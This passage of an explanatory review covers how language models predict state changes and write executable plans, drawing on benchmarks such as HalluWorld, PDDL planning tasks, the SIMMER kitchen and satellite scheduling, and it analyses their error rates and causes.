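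The gridworlds are hard even for models that do well elsewhere, possibly because the rules are unfamiliar. Training text is full of chess games and terminal commands, but Liu and colleagues designed the gridworld's mechanics themselves. Two pairs of levels have the same layout, but in one pair a pressure plate opens a gate permanently, and in the other the gate locks again once the weight comes off. GPT-5.5 erred on about 37% of questions about the permanent gates and 17.5% of questions about the ones that lock again. Ten of the 15 model configurations erred more often on the permanent gates, and for DeepSeek-V3 the rates were 61% and 11%. We would expect this pattern if the models tend to assume that a gate closes again when nothing holds it open. A model could then predict the wrong state even if it reasoned correctly from that assumption.

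Another possible explanation is how the researchers displayed the gridworlds. They used three displays: a list of objects, a map made of characters, and a longer display that combined both with earlier observations. GPT-5.5's error rate was 1.1% with the list, 3.1% with the map and 21.3% with the longest display. All nine causal levels used only the longest display, so it is unclear how much of their difficulty came from the questions and how much from the display.

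The question types also overlap. In one "memory" level, objects drift down a river, and the model has to calculate where they are after nine steps. Answering these questions takes prediction as much as memory, and GPT-5.5 got 22.9% of them wrong.

HalluWorld is good evidence against a general causal deficit in GPT-5.5. It doesn't show whether the remaining difficulty comes from unfamiliar rules, long displays or both. Presenting the causal levels as a plain list, with every rule stated, would do much to settle this.

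### When longer reasoning helps

Extended reasoning had almost no effect on GPT-5.5's causal errors in the gridworlds and a huge one in chess:

| GPT-5.5, causal errors | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds | 24.5% | 25.3% |
| Chess | 43.0% | 1.0% |
| Terminal | 6.6% | 0.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's causal errors in the gridworld rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the maximum reasoning setting, while in the terminal they fell from 10.4% to 4.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. Another possible explanation, based on the gate results, is that reasoning helps a model apply rules it knows but doesn't help it identify which rule an invented world follows.

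Computer programs are a useful comparison because the rules of a programming language are fixed and familiar. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 74.8% of results correctly with high reasoning and 25.2% with reasoning off. With high reasoning, it correctly predicted 93.0% of short final outputs but only about 65% of program states at checkpoints.

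Comparisons between models in HalluWorld are less reliable because the output limits were unequal. Reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), while ordinary models could write up to 256. Liu and colleagues therefore say the gap between the two groups in the terminal is an upper bound on their difference in ability. A model may well need more than 256 tokens to work through a chess position.

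### Displays and written notices

How well a model uses the same facts can depend on their format. GPT-4o-mini answered 18.8% of gridworld questions incorrectly when given the list and 39.5% when given the map, although the two sets of levels were not identical. No format was best for everything. When models answered questions along a recorded route, the list beat the map in five of six perceptual worlds, but the map beat the longest display in four of five worlds that tested uncertainty.

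Some models also made fewer errors when they read the route as a running exchange of actions and results. GPT-5.5's error rate was 27.4% in this form and 40.7% when it saw the same states without the exchange. Five of the 12 models showed a statistically significant improvement, and none got significantly worse. Every model read moves chosen by GPT-5.4-mini, so the benefit came from seeing what each action did rather than from choosing it.

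Liu and colleagues also found that models often rely on written notices rather than what they can observe. In the river level, an old notice gives the objects' starting positions, and models tended to repeat those instead of calculating how far the objects had drifted. The clearest evidence comes from chess, where the researchers put a one-line code for the position, with two pieces swapped, next to a correct drawing of the board. GPT-5.5's causal errors rose from 1% to 9%, and o3's from 2% to 11%.

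They also argue that even an accurate notice can make a model's predictions worse. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on questions about the permanent gates rose from 28.4% without a notice to 42.0% with one that correctly stated the rule. But eight of the 15 configurations did better with the notice, including GPT-4o-mini, whose error rate fell from 28.7% to 8.8%.

### Training on recorded transitions

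If unfamiliar rules are part of the problem, practice in the environment should help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, had GPT-4o act in text environments and recorded what happened, including its failures. They then trained two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the environment's next response. For a fifth environment, which consists of single tool calls, they used an existing public dataset. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B with much larger models that had seen only three examples:

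| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 67.1% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (school science) | 73.1% | 49.4% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 44.3% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 65.9% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, calls this advantage of trained models one of the field's most consistent findings. Part of the advantage comes from wording, because a prediction in this test has to match the environment's response exactly, and a model that predicts the right change in different words gets no credit. GPT-5 scored 9.2% in TextWorld with no examples and 44.3% with three. Three examples can teach a model how a game phrases its messages much more easily than how the game works. The scores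 of zero for tool calls are probably due more to the exact-match requirement than to poor prediction.

How much training data a model needs depends on the environment. Accuracy in the household, science and adventure environments levelled off after about 20,000 recorded runs. In the shop, it kept improving up to about 70,000 runs, and for tool calls it was still improving at 160,000 examples. The household model also worked in rooms and layouts it had not seen in training.

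Predicting changes in a new environment is harder for trained models. GlobeBench includes two models trained specifically to simulate text environments, and they came 15th and 19th of 20. One belongs to Patronus AI, the company that built the benchmark. Saban and colleagues did not test the models from which these two were trained, so the training may have helped, but it did not give them a general skill that could compete with the best models without such training.

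### What happens over many steps

All the scores so far are for one prediction at a time, and Wang, Todd and colleagues gave GPT-4 the true state before each one. To estimate what would happen if a model had to continue from its own predictions, Wang, Todd and colleagues raised GPT-4's best score to the tenth power:

0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

On this estimate, GPT-4 would get two steps in a row right about 36% of the time, five steps about 8% of the time, and ten steps about 0.6% of the time.

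Like the earlier formula for long runs, this assumes independent errors at a constant rate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) turn the same assumption around to find how long a run can be. If a model is right with probability p at each step, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a run of about 69 steps has an even chance of being flawless. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, makes that run ten times as long, or about 693 steps.

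The assumption can hold well enough in a uniform environment. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026), one small model trained on mazes correctly predicted 98.09% of individual observations and 86.9% of complete eight-step sequences. The formula gives 0.9809⁸, or 85.7%, for the full sequence.

GPT-4's text games were much less uniform, and that alone could make the estimate far too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 99.8% of the time in half the games and 20% of the time in the rest, for an average of 59.9%. Its chance of getting ten steps in a row right is 98% in the easy games and almost zero in the hard ones. About 49% of its runs are therefore perfect overall, while raising the average accuracy to the tenth power gives an estimate of only 0.6%.

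Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the next step was, even for very large models. Qwen3 models with extended reasoning did not have this problem. A later section discusses why agents lose track of the state during real tasks.

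Some errors in an agent's record disappear later in the run. If the agent wrongly records the fridge as closed and the robot later closes it, the record becomes correct. But the formula counts that run as a failure from the first mistake onwards.

Li, Wang and colleagues measured long runs more directly. They let agents act inside a trained model's simulated world, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the repeated actions divided by the agents' normal success rate, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates were equal. With the trained Qwen model, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but 0.67 in WebShop, where search results are hard to predict. GPT-4o's ratio in WebShop rose from 0.56 to nearly 1 when the simulation started from real search results.

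A plan can work even if the simulation got some details wrong, so a high ratio doesn't mean that every predicted state was right. Some results were also far below the average. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside the simulation, but its actions worked in only 69% of the real games. Li, Wang and colleagues think weaker agents do worse because they reach situations that GPT-4o's recorded runs don't cover. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, training on runs from four different agents instead of one raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

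### Predicting ten steps ahead

A model can predict the effects of several actions at once. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, gave a model the whole sequence of future actions and trained it to list only the changes that each action makes. An ordinary program then applies those changes to the starting state. Anything the model doesn't list stays the same, as in the STRIPS rules. The training included rewards for accurate predictions, which the RLVR-World project also uses.

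One of their tests is CEO-Bench, a simulated company. The score, out of 100, reflects predictions of cash, subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues:

| Method | 1 step ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last known state | 90.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.2, without special training | 92.7 | 69.5 |
| Trained model, one step at a time | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained model, list of changes | 93.8 | 81.7 |

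When predicting one step ahead, GPT-5.2 is less than three points better than assuming that nothing changes. The differences between methods only become clear further ahead. In Jericho, a collection of text adventures, predicting one step at a time gave more accurate game scores than listing changes did at one and five steps ahead, but less accurate ones from ten steps on.

To test how an error spreads, Wang, Gao and colleagues added a false fact to the starting state: the company was losing $5,000 a week. A model that fed each predicted state into its next prediction scored 8 points lower after one step and 12 points lower after ten, with no steady rise in between. The error persisted but did not grow exponentially. The model that listed changes scored 1.7 points lower on average. Reward training explains part of that robustness, since an earlier version of the same model scored 5.4 points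 lower.

Their last test measured whether the predictions depend on the actions. The researchers continued the same company history under three plans, including aggressive growth and cost cutting. A model that uses the actions should make a prediction closer to the outcome of the plan it received than to the outcomes of the others. The researchers measured how much closer each model's predictions were, then subtracted the same margin for a forecasting program that wasn't given the plan. The model that listed changes came out slightly ahead of that program, by 0.024. Two trained models that predicted directly from the history came out behind it, at −0.036 and −0.040, even though both had scored at least 70 when predicting ten steps ahead. These two models could forecast roughly where a company would end up without reliably distinguishing the results of different plans.

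## Can language models write plans in which every step is possible?

The best models can often write such plans for formal puzzles whose rules are fully stated. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved 245 of 360 such puzzles, more than the best conventional planning program did. In a simulated kitchen, however, no model from about the same time wrote error-free plans for more than 17 of 100 recipes. The models in the kitchen test had less room to reason, and they had not been told some of the rules they broke.

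### Stacking blocks

Most of the early evidence comes from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves coloured blocks between a table and stacks. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) included it in a test that later studies commonly used. The prompt gives the rules in plain English, such as that the hand holds one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top. It then shows one solved puzzle and sets a new one. A program replays the model's plan and accepts any sequence that solves the puzzle. In one example, GPT-4 passed even though it moved a block unnecessarily and took six steps instead of four.

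*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested two models on 600 puzzles with at most five blocks. GPT-3 solved 1% of them, and InstructGPT-3, a version trained to follow instructions, solved 6.8%. Further training on solved puzzles raised GPT-3's success rate to 16.4%. Of 50 human participants, 39 (78%) came up with a valid plan. Some of the models' failed plans contained impossible steps. In a larger puzzle with a tower of seven blocks, GPT-3 put the red block on the blue one and then tried to pick up the blue one from underneath.

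The researchers also changed the names of the actions and properties while keeping the rules the same. This doesn't affect a planning program, which never uses the meaning of a name. InstructGPT-3's success rate fell from 6.8% to 1.1% with misleading words and to 0.8% with random strings. These drops are weak evidence on their own because the model solved so few puzzles to begin with, but later models showed the same weakness. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the puzzles with misleading names and 2% of those with random names. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles, 52.8% of those with misleading names, and 37.3% of those with random names.

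### 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, since updated with a model from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight types of puzzle from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers in training. In one type, an elevator carries passengers to their floors. In another, a kitchen makes sandwiches for children with allergies. PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles need at most 16 steps, while some of the new Blocksworld puzzles have hundreds of blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps.

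Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved tasks from other puzzles and a checklist, which included a reminder that every action must be possible when its turn comes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 360:

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
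|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (competition winner, speed) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner, coverage) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro led Scorpion Maidu overall, but it did better in four of the eight puzzles and worse in the other four. It solved 44 sandwich tasks to the planner's 23, but only 16 planetary rover tasks to the planner's 31. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats.

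A lead of 11 tasks is also small when each model has only one attempt. With random names instead of ordinary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery tasks and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks. Meaningless names shouldn't make a puzzle easier, so chance can probably move a score by several tasks. The rise from zero to more than 200 is far too large for chance to explain.

Some valid plans are very long, including one with 1,729 steps that GPT-5 wrote for the elevator. By the formula for long runs, a model would need about 99.96% accuracy at each step to have an even chance of writing such a plan without a mistake. That probably overstates the difficulty, because a model can choose a strategy that leaves it little to keep track of. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. Once all the blocks are on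 the table, none has anything on top of it, so most preconditions are easy to satisfy.

### Does the model need familiar names?

Every capable model still solved fewer tasks with random names, though the drop was much smaller for the newest models. The number of solved tasks fell by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Recognising the puzzles despite their random names may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro with particular tasks, but it can't explain most of the model's score. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently identified four of the eight puzzles from their structure alone. For instance, it worked out that a grid with objects to push was Sokoban, a well-known box-pushing game. If its success depended on recognition, the random names should have hurt it more in the four puzzles it never identified. Instead, it lost a net seven tasks in each group, falling from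 104 to 97 in the puzzles it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

The model used more reasoning tokens when the names were meaningless, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Even on ordinary tasks, language models need far more computing resources than conventional planners, which run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. A company that already has its problem in PDDL would therefore have little reason to give it to a language model.

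### What an unsolved task leaves open

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the tasks, and a plan that solves a task contains only possible steps, so at least 68% of its plans were executable. The true share could be as high as 100%, because Corrêa and colleagues report only how many tasks each model solved. In the other 115 tasks, the model may have broken a precondition, named an action that doesn't exist, run out of tokens, or written a plan that was possible but stopped short of the goal. The earlier results for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite showed that plans of this last kind can be common.

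A conventional planner that fails to solve a task runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, but a language model usually returns a plan anyway. The user can't tell from the plan's appearance whether it will work.

### Household plans in 2024

An earlier study did record the types of error. For Embodied Agent Interface, Li and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 or earlier in two household simulators. They put the overall rate of feasibility errors at 45.2%, including 19.5% for missing steps and 14.2% for additional steps, such as opening a box that is already open. These are results from BEHAVIOR, the simulator with the longer tasks, where a correct plan averages 14.6 steps:

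| Model | Plan could be executed | Goal reached | Missing step | Wrong order | Affordance error | Nonexistent object or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 34% | 38% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 47% | 36% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 91% | 81% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The models mostly left out steps that later steps depended on. A typical plan had the agent act while still sitting down, or fetch something from a closed container. The models rarely invented objects or misjudged what an object was for.

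The reasoning model, o1-preview, was far ahead in these tasks but not in the other simulator, VirtualHome, where 72.5% of its plans could be executed, compared with 84.6% for Mistral Large. Many of its failures there were badly formatted answers or references to things that didn't exist.

Li and colleagues attribute some of the errors to details that people leave out when they write. When asked to serve a meal, every model gave the goal as having the chicken on the table, but the correct goal was to have it on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" and assume the plate, so training text mentions plates less often than a robot would need them.

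### Raw chicken in a simulated kitchen

Lu and colleagues tested newer models in SIMMER, the cooking benchmark that introduced the concept of latent failures to this field. Its kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, and its 100 recipes need about 25 steps each. The model receives a list of the objects and their locations, the preconditions and effects of every action, and a reminder that the agent can hold only one object at a time. It writes the whole plan at once, and a program then replays it.

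SIMMER separates immediate failures from latent ones. Immediate failures are precondition violations, such as trying to slice the chicken before picking up the knife. Cutting salad on an unwashed board that was used for chicken is a latent failure, and it is irreversible. Leaving the stove on is also latent, but the robot can go back and turn it off.

These are the percentages of plans for models available in early 2026:

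| Model | Every step possible | No failure of any kind | At least one latent failure | At least one irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 17% | 32% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 13% | 56% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 11% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 1% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 1% | 46% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 0% | 52% | 45% |

Every step was possible in 26 of GPT-5.4's plans, but half of those plans would have spoiled the meal or left the kitchen unsafe. The same was true of 17 of the 34 Gemini 3 Flash plans in which every step was possible.

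The figures for latent failures are less certain than those for impossible steps. When SIMMER's program reaches an impossible action, it records the failure, applies the action's effects anyway and continues, so some of the kitchen states it checks at the end are impossible.

### Why the kitchen plans failed

Lu and colleagues sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | Example | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
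| Ignoring the robot's physical limits | Reaching for an egg while holding a bowl | Immediate |
| Losing track of the state | Pouring from an empty container | Immediate |
| Misjudging what an object allows | Chopping a liquid | Immediate |
| Inventing an object or action | Using a product the kitchen doesn't contain | Immediate |
| Missing what spreads by contact | Cutting vegetables on a board used for raw meat | Latent |
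| Skipping an unstated precaution | Cracking a dirty egg without washing it | Latent |
| Neglecting the kitchen once the dish is ready | Leaving the oven on | Latent |

The most common cause of immediate failures was ignoring the robot's physical limits, even though the models were told explicitly in the prompt that it could hold only one object. The most common cause of latent failures was failing to account for what spreads by contact. All six models showed a similar mix of causes, even though some failed much more often than others.

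Some of the immediate failures would matter little in a real kitchen. For example, SIMMER's rules require a fridge to be closed before the robot can open it, so a plan that opens an already open fridge fails. Being "error-free" is therefore a stricter standard than producing a safe meal, and the results don't show how many plans failed only because of such minor errors.

### Predicting each change before acting

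Lu and colleagues then tried a longer prompt, which they call counterfactual foresight. Before writing down each action, the model must work out what the robot is holding, where everything is, and which containers are open. It checks the action's preconditions, predicts what will change, and looks for hazards. If it finds a problem, it revises the action. GPT-5.4's share of error-free plans rose from 13% to 54%.

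Simulating each step was only one of the changes. The prompt also mentions specific hazards, such as using the same cutting board for raw protein and vegetables, which are the very things the program looks for at the end. And the researchers raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high for these runs. They also turned on extended reasoning for Claude Opus 4.6, but left the settings of the other four models alone:

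| Model | Error-free, plain prompt | Error-free, foresight prompt | More reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 54% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 52% | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 26% | no |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% | no |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 1% | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | no |

The two models given more reasoning each gained 41 percentage points. DeepSeek's gain of 25 points shows that the prompt can help by itself, but the other three models' results suggest that it doesn't do so reliably. GPT-5.4 was not run with the plain prompt at high effort, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from the prompt and how much from the extra reasoning.

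Showing GPT-5.4 a few examples of latent failures, without the foresight instructions, raised its error-free plans from 13% to 32%. The foresight runs may or may not have included these examples. The results list foresight directly below the examples as an addition, but the published foresight prompt contains only the short sample plan that is also in the plain prompt. If the runs did include the examples, 19 points of the 41-point gain could have come from them, leaving 22 for foresight and extra reasoning combined. If they didn't, the examples alone still achieved nearly half as large a gain with much less effort.

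Self-Refine, a simpler method, also did well. The model writes a plan, receives a checklist of common mistakes and corrects its own draft. GPT-5.4 reached 35% this way and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 44%, not far below its 52% with foresight. The checklist also mentions raw meat, unwashed vegetables and stoves left on. Both prompts may work partly because they include the rules the model will be judged on.

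A further experiment with GPT-5.4 supports this. Lu and colleagues split the foresight prompt into its two main parts and counted failures per plan:

| Prompt | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Keeping track of the state only | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Safety checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Full foresight prompt | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Tracking the state removed most of the impossible steps but did not reduce latent failures. A model can correctly record that the cutting board has been used for chicken and still not treat that as a problem. The safety checks, which flag such problems, halved the latent failures.

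The size of the improvement is a little uncertain. The main results imply that foresight removed 2.05 failures per plan for GPT-5.4, while the paper's significance test gives an average reduction of 1.48. Both figures point to a real improvement, but the paper doesn't explain why they differ.

### Feedback after every step

An agent that acts one step at a time can learn from error messages, which should make impossible steps less of a problem. Lu and colleagues tested this with two common methods, ReAct and Inner Monologue. In both, GPT-5.4 chose an action, saw the result and then chose the next. The third column shows how often a run had no failures at all:

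| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Error-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

Immediate failures almost disappeared, but latent failures rose by more than 70%, and the share of error-free runs hardly changed. After each step, the agent receives an update on the state of the kitchen, which shows whether an action was blocked but doesn't reveal latent failures. For example, if the robot reaches for the lettuce while still holding the chicken, the agent learns that the action failed and can have the robot put the chicken down first. But the agent gets no warning if the robot then puts the lettuce on the dirty board.

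Lu and colleagues think the repairs add to the problem, because each one adds actions that could have hidden side effects. For example, a robot that frees its hand by putting raw chicken on the counter contaminates the counter. This kind of feedback would be more useful if it also included warnings about hazards such as contamination, but many real environments can't provide them.

### Why puzzles and recipes give different results

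Newer models alone can't explain why the puzzle results are so much better, because GPT-5.4 came out after GPT-5. The puzzles weren't marked more leniently either, since a single impossible step fails a plan in both tests. Both prompts also included an instruction to check that every action was possible.

The hidden rules explain part of the gap. A PDDL task states every precondition and effect that VAL will check, while SIMMER leaves the model to infer that raw chicken contaminates a board. But hidden rules can explain only the latent failures. GPT-5.4 also wrote impossible steps in 74% of its plans, and most of these broke rules that the prompt had stated.

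Reasoning settings are a better explanation for the errors in the kitchen plans. In the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro could use tens of thousands of tokens to work out a plan. In the kitchen, GPT-5.4 ran at low effort, Qwen and Llama had their reasoning modes switched off, and no model could write more than 10,000 tokens. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, solved only 20 of the 360 puzzles (5.6%), close to the six models' average of 7.2% error-free plans in the kitchen. The share of GPT-5.4's plans with an impossible step fell from 74% to 38% with high effort and the foresight prompt.

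Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer some independent support. They gave 11 open models, none larger than 27 billion parameters, 1,040 questions about planning. Some asked whether an action was possible in a given state or what it would change. Others asked whether a goal could be reached at all, or which facts every successful plan must bring about along the way. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of separate abilities that would explain the pattern of right and wrong answers, and settled on two:

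probability of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question requires, and σ turns each difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The two probabilities are multiplied, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. For example, if the probabilities were 90% and 20%, the model would answer correctly 18% of the time, and raising the first to 99% would increase that only to 19.8%.

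The first ability, judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, judging what can be reached from a given state, barely improved with either. Impossible steps depend mainly on the first ability, so we expect them to be more common when a model has little room to reason. The evidence for exactly two abilities is modest, since the formula predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly with two abilities and 84.7% with one. The models were also much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose puzzle results show that larger models can often find a route to a distant goal.

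Kitchen tasks may also be harder because they are more varied. Even a thousand-step Blocksworld plan uses only four actions, while a recipe draws on a list of 77, each with its own preconditions, and rarely repeats a pattern for long. This explanation is still a guess, because no study has yet tested the same models on both kinds of task with the same reasoning settings.

Mistakes in the rules could also explain some failures. GPT-5.4 drafted most of SIMMER's action and object definitions, which people then corrected. The puzzles come from a competition in which many planners had already used the same rules.

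### Planning for satellites

Space missions combine strict physical limits with goals that are easy to miss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AstroAgentBench*, a benchmark first released as AstroReason-Bench, tested five agents on 35 cases, such as scheduling photographs of the Earth or adding relay satellites to a network. A satellite has to have its target in view, keep its battery above zero and leave enough time to turn between photographs. For all but the smallest turns, the turning time is

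T = Δθ ÷ ω + ω ÷ α

where Δθ is the angle of the turn, ω the satellite's maximum turning speed and α its maximum angular acceleration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite can turn at 1° per second and accelerate at 0.5° per second squared. A 30° turn takes 30 + 2 = 32 seconds. If the camera then needs 5 seconds to settle, the next photograph can't start until 37 seconds after the last one ended. A schedule that leaves 30 seconds is impossible, even though the satellite could take either photograph on its own.

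The agents worked under much better conditions than the kitchen models. Each had two hours, could write and run its own programs, and could submit draft plans to a checker. These are the results for the 35 cases:

| Agent's model | Valid plans | Valid plans that scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 23 | 6 |

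Of the 175 runs, 22 ended with an invalid plan. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute most of these to invented data fields or badly formed files, so the number of physically impossible schedules was probably lower. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 planned a physically impossible observation, pointing a camera 30.041° away from straight down when the limit was 30°. The checker reported the error, and the agent corrected its model of the orbit.

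GPT-5.4 wrote error-free plans for 13 of 100 recipes and valid plans for all 35 missions. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the mission result shows that the recipe score is not a fixed limit on what the model can do. On the missions, the model had high reasoning effort, its own code and a checker, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

A valid plan could still be useless. In the cases about photographing whole regions, Claude Opus 4.6 named a field `roll_angle_deg` in its five schedules, but the instructions specified `roll_deg`. The checker found no usable actions and treated the schedules as empty. An empty schedule breaks no physical rule, so all five passed as valid, although they covered none of the ground. They averaged 21 points out of 100 because the scoring rewards plans that use few actions and little battery power.

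## Why do agents lose track of the world while acting?

Language models can do worse when they act one step at a time than when they write a whole plan in advance, even though acting step by step lets them look at their environment between steps. In a study from October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that models solved at best 77.5% of the solvable tasks by writing complete plans and 40% by acting step by step. They used four older models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, because none is a reasoning model. The prompting methods they wanted to test date from before reasoning models, which already do part of what those methods add.

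### Two ways to solve fifty tasks

The 50 tasks cover five kinds of problem, with eight solvable and two unsolvable tasks of each kind. Three kinds are standard in planning research: Blocksworld, carrying balls between rooms with two grippers, and delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. In the two kinds created for the study, the agent either assigns traffic to computer servers with limited capacity or places patients in hospital beds that need cleaning after each patient leaves. The shortest solution to each solvable task has between 2 and 63 actions. Hidden PDDL rules determine whether each action is possible.

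In 1,200 episodes, the four models each read a prose description of the task and wrote a complete plan, using one of six prompting methods. In the other 600, the same models acted through nine tools, using one of three agent designs. Seven of the tools only inspect the task, for example by listing the objects or showing the current state. One carries out an action, and one ends the episode. A successful action returns only a confirmation, so the agent has to work out the new state itself or use a tool to look it up. An impossible action ends the episode.

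These are the shares of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved. The last column is for ReAct, the simplest of the three designs, which no other design beat with any model:

| Model | Complete plan, plain prompt | Complete plan, best method | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
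| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

GPT-4o's fall from 77.5% to 40% is measured from its best score across six methods to its best across three. It reached 77.5% with a prompt to think step by step before planning. The fall from its plain-prompt score is 17.5 points. ReAct agents also write down a thought before each tool call, so neither comparison is between fully equivalent methods. Still, success fell in all five kinds of problem, and the average over all models and methods fell from 38% to 21%.

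### Why acting should be no harder than planning

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that step-by-step action can always match planning in their environment. Take any model that writes complete plans. An agent can copy its results as follows:

1. It calls four inspection tools, which return the goal, the objects, the action rules and the current state.
2. It writes a complete plan from this information, just as the planner would.
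3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and then ends the episode.

If the plan is valid, γ is defined at every step. The simulator is deterministic and uses the same γ and starting state, so an agent that follows the plan also reaches the goal unless it runs out of tool calls. A plan with T actions needs T + 5 calls, and the limit is 20 or three times the length of the shortest solution, whichever is larger. For the longest task, the agent needs 68 calls and may make 189. Every successful plan in the study would have fit within the limit.

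The proof shows that a good enough agent could close the gap. It doesn't show that the models had an equal chance in practice, because the instructions differed. The agents were told to read the task overview and the rules, propose one action at a time, and look at the state only if they were unsure, with no suggestion that they write a full plan first.

The planner and the agent also got differently worded goals. In one server task, the planner's goal requires all three batches of traffic to end up on server `s1_eu`. The agent's goal is to put traffic onto one server "if possible", and the agent has to infer which one from the instruction to switch off `s2_eu`. A vaguer goal might make an agent succeed less often, but it doesn't explain why agents so often tried impossible actions.

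### Acting without looking

Impossible actions ended 66% to 68% of the step-by-step episodes on solvable tasks, depending on the agent design. They were already common in complete plans, 46% to 64% of which contained at least one. The agents could have caught many of these errors by asking for the current state, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. An average episode had 5.8 actions and 0.5 state checks. In 58% of the episodes with at least one action, the agent never checked the state.

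Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues argue that this can't be the reason agents did worse than planners, since planners never check anything. They suspect instead that agents are overconfident, committing to each action before they have a complete plan and relying on beliefs about the state that they rarely test.

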